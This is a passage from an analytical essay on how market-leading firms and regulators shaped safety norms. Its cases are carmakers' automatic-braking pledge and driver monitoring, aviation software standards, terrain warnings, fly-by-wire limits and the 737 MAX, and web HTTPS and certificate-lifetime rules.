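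Vehicles that testers had ignored offer a rough comparison with passenger cars. In October 2026 IIHS published its first crash-avoidance ratings for cargo vans and heavy pickups, and many were marginal or poor. Many federal safety standards also do not apply to these vehicles. Some of the vehicles are made by companies whose passenger cars do well, so ignorance of the technology cannot explain the difference. Vans also go longer between redesigns than cars, which may explain part of it.

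### The 2016 pledge on automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking uses forward-facing sensors, such as cameras and radar, to alert a driver who is about to hit something, and it brakes the car if the driver fails to react. Volvo made a low-speed version standard on one model in 2008. In March 2016, after a public challenge from NHTSA and IIHS, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of American sales promised to make automatic braking standard on nearly all light vehicles by the production year that began in September 2022. They had until 2025 for heavier pickups and vans. IIHS (2016) reported that NHTSA expected the pledge to make the feature standard three years sooner than a regulation could.

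Consumer groups had asked NHTSA for a binding rule two months earlier. They objected that the pledge was unenforceable and required less than NHTSA's own ratings, and they sued when the agency did not answer. In January 2017 NHTSA refused to start work on a rule, though it reserved the right to reconsider. It argued in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017) that the pledge and the ratings together would bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a regulation, and sooner.

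The carmakers kept their pledge to equip their vehicles with automatic emergency braking. In 2017, the share of vehicles equipped ranged from 2 percent at Ford and 20 percent at GM to 96 percent at Mercedes and 99.8 percent at Tesla, according to NHTSA. By December 2020, ten companies had met the 95 percent target early, but five still equipped fewer than half their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). GM went from 73 percent to 98 percent in the final year. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) confirmed that all 20 carmakers had met the target. GM had equipped 6 percent of its heavier vehicles by then, but IIHS has since announced that carmakers also met the final goal for that group.

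The largest American companies did not set this norm. They were among the slowest to begin and finished close to the deadline. A regulator and an insurers' institute wrote the terms, and smaller and more expensive brands showed that the technology could be standard. Each company's progress was counted publicly, so none could fall behind unnoticed.

The pledge led to near-universal fitting because its requirements were easy to meet. Congress ordered a binding rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in 2024 with much harder tests.

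| | 2016 pledge | 2024 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid all contact, in tests at up to 50 mph with no braking by the driver and 62 mph with some |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid all contact in tests at up to 40 mph, by day and in darkness |
| Speeds at which the system must work | Test speeds only | Up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians |
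| Deadline for most new cars | September 2022 | September 2029 |
| Enforcement | Carmakers' own reports | Federal law |

A car could meet the pledge's braking standard by slowing from 12 miles per hour to 2, even if it did not brake at all in the 25 mph test. It could also meet the standard by slowing from 25 mph to 15 before hitting the car in front. A car travelling at 62 mph has about six times the kinetic energy of one at 25. NHTSA noted in 2024 that most deaths and injuries happen above the pledge's test speeds. It expected the new rule to save at least 362 lives a year, mostly through better software, at a cost of about $354 million a year.

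The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry association, took the rule to court in January 2025. Its *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) says that only one vehicle in NHTSA's tests met the stopping requirements, and that the industry would prefer the European standard, which also accepts reduced crash severity. It cites the completed 2016 pledge as proof of good faith. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the lawsuit has been on hold since February 2025, when the new administration began reviewing the rule.

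On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is open for public comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule, although its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as settled. NHTSA justifies the delay by saying that 2025 models still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because 90 percent of new cars already have some form of the technology.

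Whether the pledge made the norm stricter or weaker depends on the date. From 2017 to 2023 it put basic automatic braking into millions of cars that would otherwise have lacked it, and IIHS expected it to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. It was also NHTSA's main reason for refusing a rule in 2017. Lutz and colleagues predict that an early commitment by a leading firm produces a weaker legal minimum. That part of their prediction failed, since the eventual minimum was far stricter than the pledge, but the minimum will take effect at least twelve years after NHTSA turned down the petition. Carmakers also reached the pledged level faster than they have moved beyond it. This is consistent with building to the test, though stopping without contact at 60 miles per hour in the dark is also harder.

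### Tesla and driver monitoring

Tesla had moved first on automatic braking, and nearly all its cars met the pledge five years early. It was also the best-known seller of partly automated driving, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes but the driver must keep watching the road. Tesla introduced its system, Autopilot, in 2015. The car checked whether the driver was paying attention by sensing pressure on the steering wheel, which a driver could apply while looking at a phone.

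In 2017 GM launched a rival system, Super Cruise, with a camera that tracks where the driver is looking. That year, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended that six carmakers find better ways to detect inattention. Five replied, but Tesla still had not by early 2020. Tesla, the technology leader, followed GM on this practice in 2021, when it began using a camera inside the car to monitor drivers.

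The competition between the two methods did not produce a strict norm. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (March 2024) rated 14 systems from nine brands. Eleven were poor, two were marginal and one, from Lexus, was acceptable. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists both Tesla systems and Ford's among the poor ones and GM's Super Cruise as marginal. To earn a good rating, a car must monitor the driver's gaze and hand position and escalate its warnings. The system must also not run if the driver's seat belt is unfastened or automatic braking is off.

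Tesla may have encouraged other carmakers to sell such systems early with light safeguards, but the ratings cannot show this, because its rivals also had no federal rules to follow. IIHS's president told CleanTechnica that the institute wrote its criteria for that reason. Ford's system was rated poor even though it uses a camera, and NHTSA began investigating it in 2024 after two fatal crashes.

American regulators have acted through recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings, and four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the changes worked. The agency has not issued a general standard for driver monitoring, and Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes it as pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers. In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version of the company's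 more advanced system would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most American states forbid texting while driving.

Europe has instead relied on regulation. Since July 2024 the European Union has required new car models to warn distracted drivers, and since July 2026 the requirement has covered every new car. In countries that apply it, a United Nations regulation that took effect in September 2024 sets further rules for partly automated systems, including how they must keep the driver engaged.

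In the United States, that leaves the insurers' ratings as the main source of pressure, but IIHS has not yet used them fully. The criteria in its *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) cover crash protection, headlights and automatic braking but not driver monitoring. Tesla's Model Y won the top award that September, so a carmaker can still earn the rating buyers are most likely to see even if it doesn't improve how its cars monitor the driver.

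## Case histories from aircraft electronics

An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has approved its design, whereas a carmaker can go on selling a model that does badly in crash-test ratings. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both take much of the technical content of their rules from committees on which the industry sits. The market leaders, Boeing and Airbus, make nearly all large airliners. Boeing was the larger for most of the jet age, until Airbus overtook it in annual deliveries in 2003.

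### Committees that write the standards

American airlines founded Aeronautical Radio, Incorporated (ARINC) in 1929 to run their radio communications. Its committees later began agreeing on common specifications for the electronic boxes that airlines buy. A specification fixes a box's size, connectors, signals and functions, but leaves the inside to the manufacturer. An airline can then replace one supplier's radio with another's without rewiring the aircraft. Airlines led this work because they bore the cost when every supplier's equipment was different, as Bell's companies did with exchange equipment.

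A manufacturer's size did not guarantee that its design would become common. The committees based the ARINC 629 data network on a Boeing design, and Boeing used it in the 777, which entered service in 1995, but it never became the usual choice elsewhere. Airbus later developed a different network for its A380. The committees published it as part of ARINC 664, and Boeing, Airbus's main competitor, adopted a version for the 787.

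Standards for how equipment must perform come mostly from RTCA, a non-profit organisation founded in 1935. Its committees consist of volunteers from manufacturers, suppliers, airlines, universities and regulators, who work by consensus. Their best-known document is DO-178, on aircraft software. RTCA issued it in 1982 and revised it in 1985, 1992 and 2011, working with a European counterpart that publishes the same text. The FAA accepts DO-178 as one way of showing that software is fit to fly, and developers may propose another. Few do, since they would first have to persuade the regulator that their method was as good.

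DO-178 sorts software into five levels according to the worst that could happen if it failed.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 71 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew barely able to cope | 69 |
| C | Much more work for the crew, discomfort or minor injuries | 62 |
| D | Slight inconvenience | 26 |
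| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The levels also differ in how thoroughly developers must test. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and either its landing gear or its flaps are up. At Level C, the tests need only run every line of the program. At Level B, they must also turn the warning both on and off. At Level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. Four well-chosen tests of the eight possible combinations are enough to show this. With ten conditions, the minimum is usually 11 tests out of 1,024.

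Boeing engineers did much to develop this Level A method, so a leading manufacturer helped make the standard stricter. Large firms can also spare engineers for years of meetings more easily than small ones. But it is hard to tell how much of DO-178 the largest firms are responsible for, because decisions are made by consensus, without recorded votes, and regulators take part in the work.

A separate analysis of the whole system determines how bad a software failure would be, and this sets the software's level. DO-178 specifies how carefully to write and test software at that level. If the analysis is too optimistic, a developer can follow the standard faithfully and still produce something dangerous.

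### Warning pilots about the ground

In the 1960s and early 1970s, crews repeatedly flew airliners in good working order into hills, mountains or the sea because they did not know how close the ground was. Don Bateman, an engineer at an equipment supplier that later became part of Honeywell, developed the ground proximity warning system to alert them. It used the radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The system warned the crew if the aircraft was sinking too fast, if the terrain beneath it was rising too quickly, or if it was low without being ready to land.

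Accident investigators wanted such a device before the regulator did. The FAA had answered an earlier recommendation by pointing to its 1968 rule on altitude alerts, which tell pilots when they are nearing a selected height. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that these alerts gave no information about the ground during the final approach, and in November 1971 it recommended developing a device that did. Seven weeks later, the NTSB (1971) asked the FAA to require one on all airline aircraft. Boeing and some airlines adopted Bateman's system voluntarily, but most commercial aircraft still lacked such a device three years later.

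On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in bad weather. The crew descended to 1,800 feet where the minimum safe height was 3,400, and the aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA's history of the accident, *Boeing 727-231*, lists the requirement for ground proximity warnings among the results.

The FAA had proposed the rule on 12 September, eleven weeks before the crash, according to the rule's text, *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*. It issued the final version on 18 December and gave airlines until 1 December 1975 to comply, which was less time than it had first proposed. The crash may therefore have hastened a rule that the agency had already proposed.

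Of the 31 public comments on the proposal, 18 were in favour. Several objectors argued that existing instruments and procedures already gave crews enough warning. The FAA replied that this was true if crews followed the procedures properly, but that crews were still flying into the ground. It also refused to exempt propeller aircraft with turbine engines, because it found no reason to do so in the accident record. The FAA had not yet written a detailed technical standard for the device, so it approved installations case by case. RTCA published a performance standard in 1976, after the deadline had passed.

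The first system could detect only the ground directly below, so a crew flying towards a steep mountain might get only a few seconds' warning. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, credits the system with substantially reducing this kind of accident but calls its effectiveness limited. In the 1990s, Bateman's team added satellite positioning and a digital map of the world's terrain, drawn partly from Soviet maps that went on sale after the Soviet Union collapsed. The new system compared the aircraft's path with the map and could warn a crew about a minute in advance.

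That system was nearly ready when an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, on 20 December 1995. The crew had selected the wrong radio beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains in the dark. The old warning sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The pilots pulled up but did not retract the speed brakes, wing panels that help an aircraft descend. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

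American Airlines, one of the world's largest carriers, decided to fit the new system across its fleet. Other large U.S. airlines promised, through their trade association, to do the same before any rule required it.

| Step | First system | System with a terrain map |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for airline use | Early 1970s | 1996 |
| Crash linked with the rule | December 1974, 92 deaths | December 1995, 159 deaths |
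| FAA proposes a rule | September 1974 | 1998 |
| FAA issues the rule | December 1974 | March 2000 |
| Deadline | December 1975 | March 2002 for new aircraft, March 2005 for older ones |

Imitation seems to have contributed more to the spread of the second system than to that of the first. But the airlines that followed American also had a recent crash to think about and could expect a rule if they did nothing. The FAA's deadline then also covered smaller operators, which had not made the promise. Honeywell, like Bosch with stability control, gained from every additional customer. Unlike Volvo with its seat belt, it did not give its invention away, and it sued several competitors for patent infringement.

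According to the FAA's history, the two systems helped cut the rate of these accidents from one in every three million flights to less than one in 20 million. Other precautions also helped. After TWA 514, the FAA made controllers state height restrictions on some approaches and gave them an alarm for aircraft that were too low. Publishers made approach charts clearer. The warnings work only if pilots react to them. The International Air Transport Association examined 51 accidents and incidents and found that pilots had not responded adequately in 47 percent.

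### Should a computer overrule the pilot?

On another safety question, Boeing and Airbus have disagreed since the 1980s, and neither has moved the other to its position.

In most older airliners, the pilot's controls moved the wing and tail surfaces through cables and hydraulics. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces. This allows the computers to block dangerous commands, such as one that would cause a stall. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep and it loses lift.

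Airbus was smaller than Boeing when the A320 entered service in 1988 with digital fly-by-wire and hard limits. In normal operation, the flight controls stop the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity or raising the angle of attack far enough to stall. The F-16 fighter had similar limits in the 1970s, and Airbus brought the idea to airliners. Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, followed seven years later with soft limits. Its controls get heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who keeps pulling can go past it.

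Airbus's best argument concerns emergencies like the one at Cali, where the crew of a 757 had only seconds to find the edge of the stall by feel. An A320 pilot who hears a terrain warning can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will find the steepest safe climb.

Boeing's supporters reply that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled out of control over the Pacific and fell more than 30,000 feet. The crew recovered by pulling about five times the force of gravity, twice what an A320 allows. The aircraft was badly damaged, but everyone survived. Airbus's supporters can answer that hard limits would probably have kept the aircraft from rolling over.

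Hard limits also depend on accurate sensor data. In 2008, faulty angle-of-attack readings made the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 push its nose down suddenly, injuring more than 100 people. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The computers switched to a mode without stall protection, the crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Critics of hard limits add that pilots may come to rely on a protection that can disappear when they need it.

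Airbus publishes accident rates for four generations of jets, the latest being fly-by-wire aircraft whose computers protect against extreme flight conditions. The rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is at least three-quarters lower in the fourth generation than in the third. However, Airbus also counts the Boeing 777 and 787 as fourth-generation aircraft, so the comparison supports having limits but cannot show whether hard or soft ones are better. It may also make the newer aircraft look safer than they are, because they tend to go first to airlines with good training and maintenance.

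Comparing the two designs directly would be hard because the accidents are so rare. Suppose one kind of limit led to a fatal loss of control once in 20 million flights and the other once in 10 million. An aircraft type that made a million flights a year would have about one such accident every 20 years with the first limit and one every 10 years with the second, so chance could easily make the safer design look worse for decades.

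This helps explain why the practices did not converge. Outsiders could see that the designs differed but could not tell which company was lagging, so neither faced the penalty that makes a follower catch up in the two-firm example. Regulators approved both designs, and an airline that has trained its pilots on one has a reason to stay with it. Boeing did partly follow Airbus, since its newer airliners also resist dangerous commands.

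### The 737 MAX

In the case of the 737 MAX, competition between the market leaders weakened precautions that passengers and airlines could not see. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is harsh on Boeing and the FAA, but much of it is based on Boeing's emails and presentations.

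In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. Boeing had been planning a new aircraft, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner division told employees that he did not expect the company to put new engines on the 737. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August, Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

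A revised 737 would also appeal to airlines whose pilots already flew the older version, especially if those pilots could switch without training in a flight simulator. Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective. In a December 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required the training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million on this contract. Boeing therefore had a financial incentive to keep changes small or make them look small. In 2013 management rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup calculation of airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

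The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the aircraft's nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high, but several later decisions made MCAS dangerous.

1. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds.
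2. In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes warned that calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact".
3. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. The aircraft had two, but MCAS used only one at a time.
4. In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds and move the tail much further. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed. Hours after the approval, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

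Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a false activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim software, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic in normal flight. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor, because designers have to rule out failures from a single fault only when the result would be catastrophic. The software worked as specified, so testing under DO-178 would not have caught the error.

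On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 the same sequence began on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, and 157 people died, bringing the total to 346.

Other causes contributed to the Lion Air crash. A repair shop had supplied a faulty sensor, and the crew of the previous flight had overcome the same problem but did not record how. On both aircraft, however, MCAS repeatedly commanded the nose down because of one bad sensor. Lion Air had considered simulator training for the MAX in 2017, and internal messages that Boeing released in 2020 show that its staff tried to talk the airline out of it.

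### Did the weaker practice spread?

No other manufacturer is known to have copied Boeing's use of a single angle-of-attack sensor or its silence about MCAS. Like the MAX, the A320neo was an older design with new engines, and Airbus sold it partly on how little retraining pilots needed, but it carries three angle-of-attack sensors. Judged by what competitors did, the MAX was a failure at one company and did not create a norm.

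The regulator's practice affected more companies. American manufacturers can employ staff who check designs on the FAA's behalf, so the agency does not need an expert on every component. Boeing had a unit of such staff, and in a 2016 survey, 39 percent of the members who responded perceived undue pressure. At least four members of the unit knew about the test pilot's 10-second response, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to share the result, which is itself a weakness. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents believed that the agency delegated too much to industry.

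The committee describes the result as regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees. It cites FAA managers who overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. Boeing and other manufacturers also lobbied for a law that expanded delegation, which Congress passed in October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash. This is a clearer example than the design of MCAS of a market leader helping to weaken a safety norm, because the law applied to the whole industry.

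The rules also let a new version of an old design keep some features that would not be allowed in a new design. The FAA let the MAX go without the central crew-alerting system that new airliners have commonly had since 1982, after Boeing argued that adding one would be impractical and expensive. Such a system might have reduced the two crews' confusion. Other manufacturers use these exceptions too, and Boeing did not invent them, so the MAX was an extreme use of an established practice.

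The FAA was also a leader among regulators. Other countries relied heavily on its approval of American aircraft, so its lapses affected airlines whose own governments had not examined MCAS closely. Within days of the second crash, China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX without waiting for the FAA, which did so on 13 March 2019. EASA later did its own review before letting the aircraft return, and it has since examined new Boeing designs more closely.

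### The 2020 reforms and their results

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and cannot overpower the pilot. Pilots must also train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had worked to avoid.

A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, gives the agency more control over the company employees who act on its behalf, and lets it punish managers who pressure those employees. The law also barred the FAA from approving a new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval, and Boeing asked for relief. Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing improve angle-of-attack protection across the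 MAX fleet, a change EASA had already pressed Boeing to make.

The law still slowed Boeing down. The FAA approved the smallest version, the MAX 7, in August 2026, after a process that the new requirements had significantly prolonged, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). The agency approved the largest, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner to go through all the law's requirements, which include stricter safety assessments and studies of crew behavior. Boeing reported nearly 1,000 test flights for it.

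Meanwhile, the FAA has returned some inspections to Boeing. It took over the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019 and of each new 787 in 2022, then began alternating with Boeing's own staff in September 2025. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, reports that eight months of results from the two groups were comparable, and that Boeing regained full authority over these inspections in July 2026. The comparison is good evidence about Boeing's inspections of finished aircraft, at least while the company knew the FAA was watching. It does not test the delegated review of new designs, where the checks on MCAS had failed.

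Boeing faced milder legal consequences than one might expect from the committee's findings. The Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA, then agreed in May 2025 to drop the case in return for payments and safety improvements. A judge dismissed the charge that November, over the objections of some of the victims' families.

The approval of the MAX 10 set the deadlines for the safety changes Congress had demanded. From October 2027, every new 737 must have the improved angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have until October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash, to update the MAX aircraft they already fly.

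## Measured adoption of internet security standards

Fatal crashes are so rare that decades of flying have not shown whether hard or soft limits make an airliner safer. Internet safeguards are easier to study because browsers can report how each page reached them and researchers can scan a million websites in a few days. Researchers can often count a safeguard's users month by month, but not the people it has kept from harm. In this section, the market leader is the company with the most users. Among browsers that has been Google, whose Chrome has had about two thirds of the market in recent years.

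When a browser loads a page over HTTP, the web's original protocol, anyone who controls part of the network between the browser and the site can read or change the page. HTTPS encrypts the connection and checks that the browser has reached the right site. The check depends on a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, usually a company that sells certificates, signs the file after confirming that the applicant controls the name.

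Browsers accept a certificate only if it comes from an authority that the browser or operating system maker trusts. If an authority loses this trust, its certificates have little value, because visitors to its customers' sites see a full-page warning. Browser makers are therefore gatekeepers, as the Bell companies were for makers of exchange equipment, although browser makers buy nothing from the authorities. *Changes to Certification Authorities and certificates* says that Apple removes authorities that have problems complying with its rules. In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest authorities, after repeated lapses. Symantec sold the business within months.

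### Encrypted web traffic

*The State of https Adoption on the Web*, by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, reports that Firefox users loaded under 30 percent of pages over HTTPS in 2014 and over 80 percent by the end of 2024. Chrome's figures are higher, partly because the older Firefox counts miss some encrypted pages. The measured share also depends on what is counted. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017), by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, gives the example of two people who open the same nine unencrypted search results from Google's encrypted page. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10 percent of her page loads use HTTPS. The other returns with the back button, reloading Google each time, and reaches 50 percent.

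In August 2014, Google (2014) announced that its search engine would slightly favour sites with HTTPS, a change that affected fewer than 1 percent of searches. Two years later, HTTPS sites made up 30 percent of Google's results (Search Engine Watch, 2016). But several large services had adopted HTTPS for other reasons, including public alarm about government surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018) lists YouTube's move in 2014, Wikipedia's in 2015, and the late 2014 decision by Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for a very large number of sites, to offer HTTPS to all its customers. Wikipedia appears in so many searches that its switch would have raised the HTTPS share of results even if no site had cared about its ranking.

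Small sites faced a different obstacle. A site owner usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to replace it. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016) attributes the delay in encrypting the web to technical complexity and poor economic incentives. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority set up by people from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software installs and renews them. By January 2017, more than 20 million were in use.

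Felt and colleagues scanned about a million sites in April 2016 and again in February 2017. The share that offered HTTPS rose from 30 to 40 percent, and the share that sent every visitor to it rose from 5 to 10 percent. Felt and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace, which turned on HTTPS for their customers. The two effects cannot be neatly separated because some platforms got their certificates from Let's Encrypt. Among 100 of the most popular sites outside Google, the share that used HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 percent in a year. They attribute that rise to public demand and to new features that browsers allow only on HTTPS pages, such as the scripts that let a site work offline.

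In January 2017 Chrome began to show the words "not secure" beside the address of any HTTP page that asked for a password or card number. In October 2017 it extended the label to HTTP pages where the user typed anything, and in July 2018 to all HTTP pages. The rise in HTTPS was well under way by then. Let's Encrypt, using Firefox data, put the encrypted share of page loads at 46 percent at the start of 2017, 67 percent a year later and 77 percent at the end of 2018. In relative terms, the unencrypted share fell by about 39 percent in 2017 and about 30 percent in 2018, so the change slowed in the year when Chrome labelled all HTTP pages.

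Judging by the figures, the labels still seem to have sped up a change that free certificates and the large sites had started. The sites that remained on HTTP in 2018 were probably the hardest to move, and some owners will have switched early because Google had said in September 2016 that it would eventually label every HTTP page.

Total HTTPS traffic can rise when one company changes its own servers. In 2016, Google and Facebook accounted for about 65 percent of the HTTPS traffic in the network data behind *You, the Web and Your Device*. Most page visits were encrypted in April 2018, but Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) attribute this to a minority of popular sites. A market leader that encrypts its own service protects many people at once, but the traffic figures are then weak evidence of whether other firms followed.

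The share of page loads in Chrome using HTTPS levelled off around 2020 at 95 to 99 percent, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Chrome 154, due in October 2026, is to ask permission by default before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. The setting has been optional in Chrome since 2022. Firefox has a similar option, but Kerschbaumer and colleagues report that only about two million people ever turned it on and about a third of them turned it off again. The default matters because very few people choose such protection for themselves, but a browser maker can impose it without driving users away only once nearly all sites comply.

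### What a jump after a deadline proves

Suppose 40 percent of sites use some safeguard in January, and the share is growing by one point a month. A browser maker announces a rule that will start on 1 July. The share is 46 percent on that day and 64 percent at the end of December. Six of those 18 points would have come anyway, so the estimated effect of the rule is 12 points. That estimate is too low if some sites adopted the safeguard in the spring because of the announcement, and too high if a free installation tool released in June also increased adoption.

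Adoption totals alone cannot show whether a rule caused a change, but the details of the change often can. If two-year certificates are common on 31 August and nobody issues one on 1 September, a rule that took effect that day is almost the only plausible explanation. An unusual value, such as a 398-day certificate lifetime, is equally strong evidence because nobody would choose it without a rule. A comparison group also helps, such as sites in a country or on a network that the rule did not reach.

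HTTPS offers little evidence of this kind. Google's search ranking change and browser labels applied everywhere and made HTTP less attractive without forbidding it. Yet in February 2017, Chrome users on Windows loaded 63 percent of pages over HTTPS in the United States, 36 percent in Japan and 29 percent in South Korea, so local conditions must have mattered a great deal too.

A sharp rise in adoption when a rule takes effect shows that the rule changed what people did, but not whether it had to come from the market leader or whether it made anyone safer.

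### How long a certificate may last

A certificate records who controlled a domain name on the day the certificate authority checked. If a thief copies the private key, or the domain changes hands, the old certificate keeps working until it expires. Authorities can revoke certificates, but browsers cannot check for revocation quickly and reliably. Long lifetimes also delay repairs to the whole system. According to Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020), the web took five years to get rid of certificates that relied on the broken MD5 hash function, because some of them were valid for five years.

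Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. A proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers. Helme, a security researcher, records that a proposal to limit certificates to one year failed in February 2017. The members settled on a limit of 825 days.

In 2019 Google proposed a limit of 398 days on the lifetime of website certificates. All seven voters on the browser side were in favour, but the certificate authorities rejected it by 20 votes to 11 (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019). Bailey's *Ballot SC22* (2019) explains that Entrust, a large authority, voted no because the proposal addressed "certain hypothetical security issues" without a full analysis of the benefits, and because website owners disliked it. In a poll by DigiCert, another authority, 81 percent of the customers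 who responded were opposed, and 70 percent had no automation for replacing certificates. The authorities were responding to their paying customers, while visitors to those websites, whom shorter lifetimes would protect, were represented only by the browser makers.

In February 2020 Apple stopped waiting for agreement and told the forum that its software would reject any certificate issued from 1 September that was valid for more than 398 days. Entrust (2020) warned that Apple might also stop trusting any authority that issued such a certificate. When Wilson (2020) reported the decision to a Mozilla mailing list in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, a Mozilla employee replied that the forum should have settled it but that "the ball is already rolling". In June Google's *Chrome Browser Update* (2020) announced the "same restrictions as Apple". Mozilla surveyed the authorities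 it trusted and found in July that all of them already planned to comply by the deadline.

A week later the forum wrote the limit into its own rules, along with other requirements that browser makers had imposed separately. Authorities voted 15 to 4 in favour. Seven of the fifteen, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, had voted against the limit ten months earlier, as had all four opponents. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020), the forum merged the rules because an authority that wanted every browser's trust already had to obey the strictest combination of their policies.

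Helme put Safari's share of the browser market at about 18 percent when Apple acted, far below Chrome's. That share was enough because a website normally shows the same certificate to all its visitors and cannot risk losing nearly a fifth of them. The market leader had proposed the limit on certificate lifetimes, but a rival with a much smaller share enforced it. This counts against the strong claim about leadership if leadership means market share, but Apple still controlled what hundreds of millions of devices would accept, which a small firm does not.

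There is good evidence with clear dates here. Sleevi reported in *GoDaddy* that the company had issued certificates valid for more than 398 days after the deadline had passed. But an authority now had to explain such a certificate publicly as a mistake, when a few days earlier it would have been an ordinary sale.

In April 2025 the forum voted on Apple's proposal for a 47-day limit. Twenty-five authorities voted yes, none voted no and five abstained, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). At least six of the authorities in favour had opposed a 398-day limit in 2019.

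| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime allowed |
|---|---|
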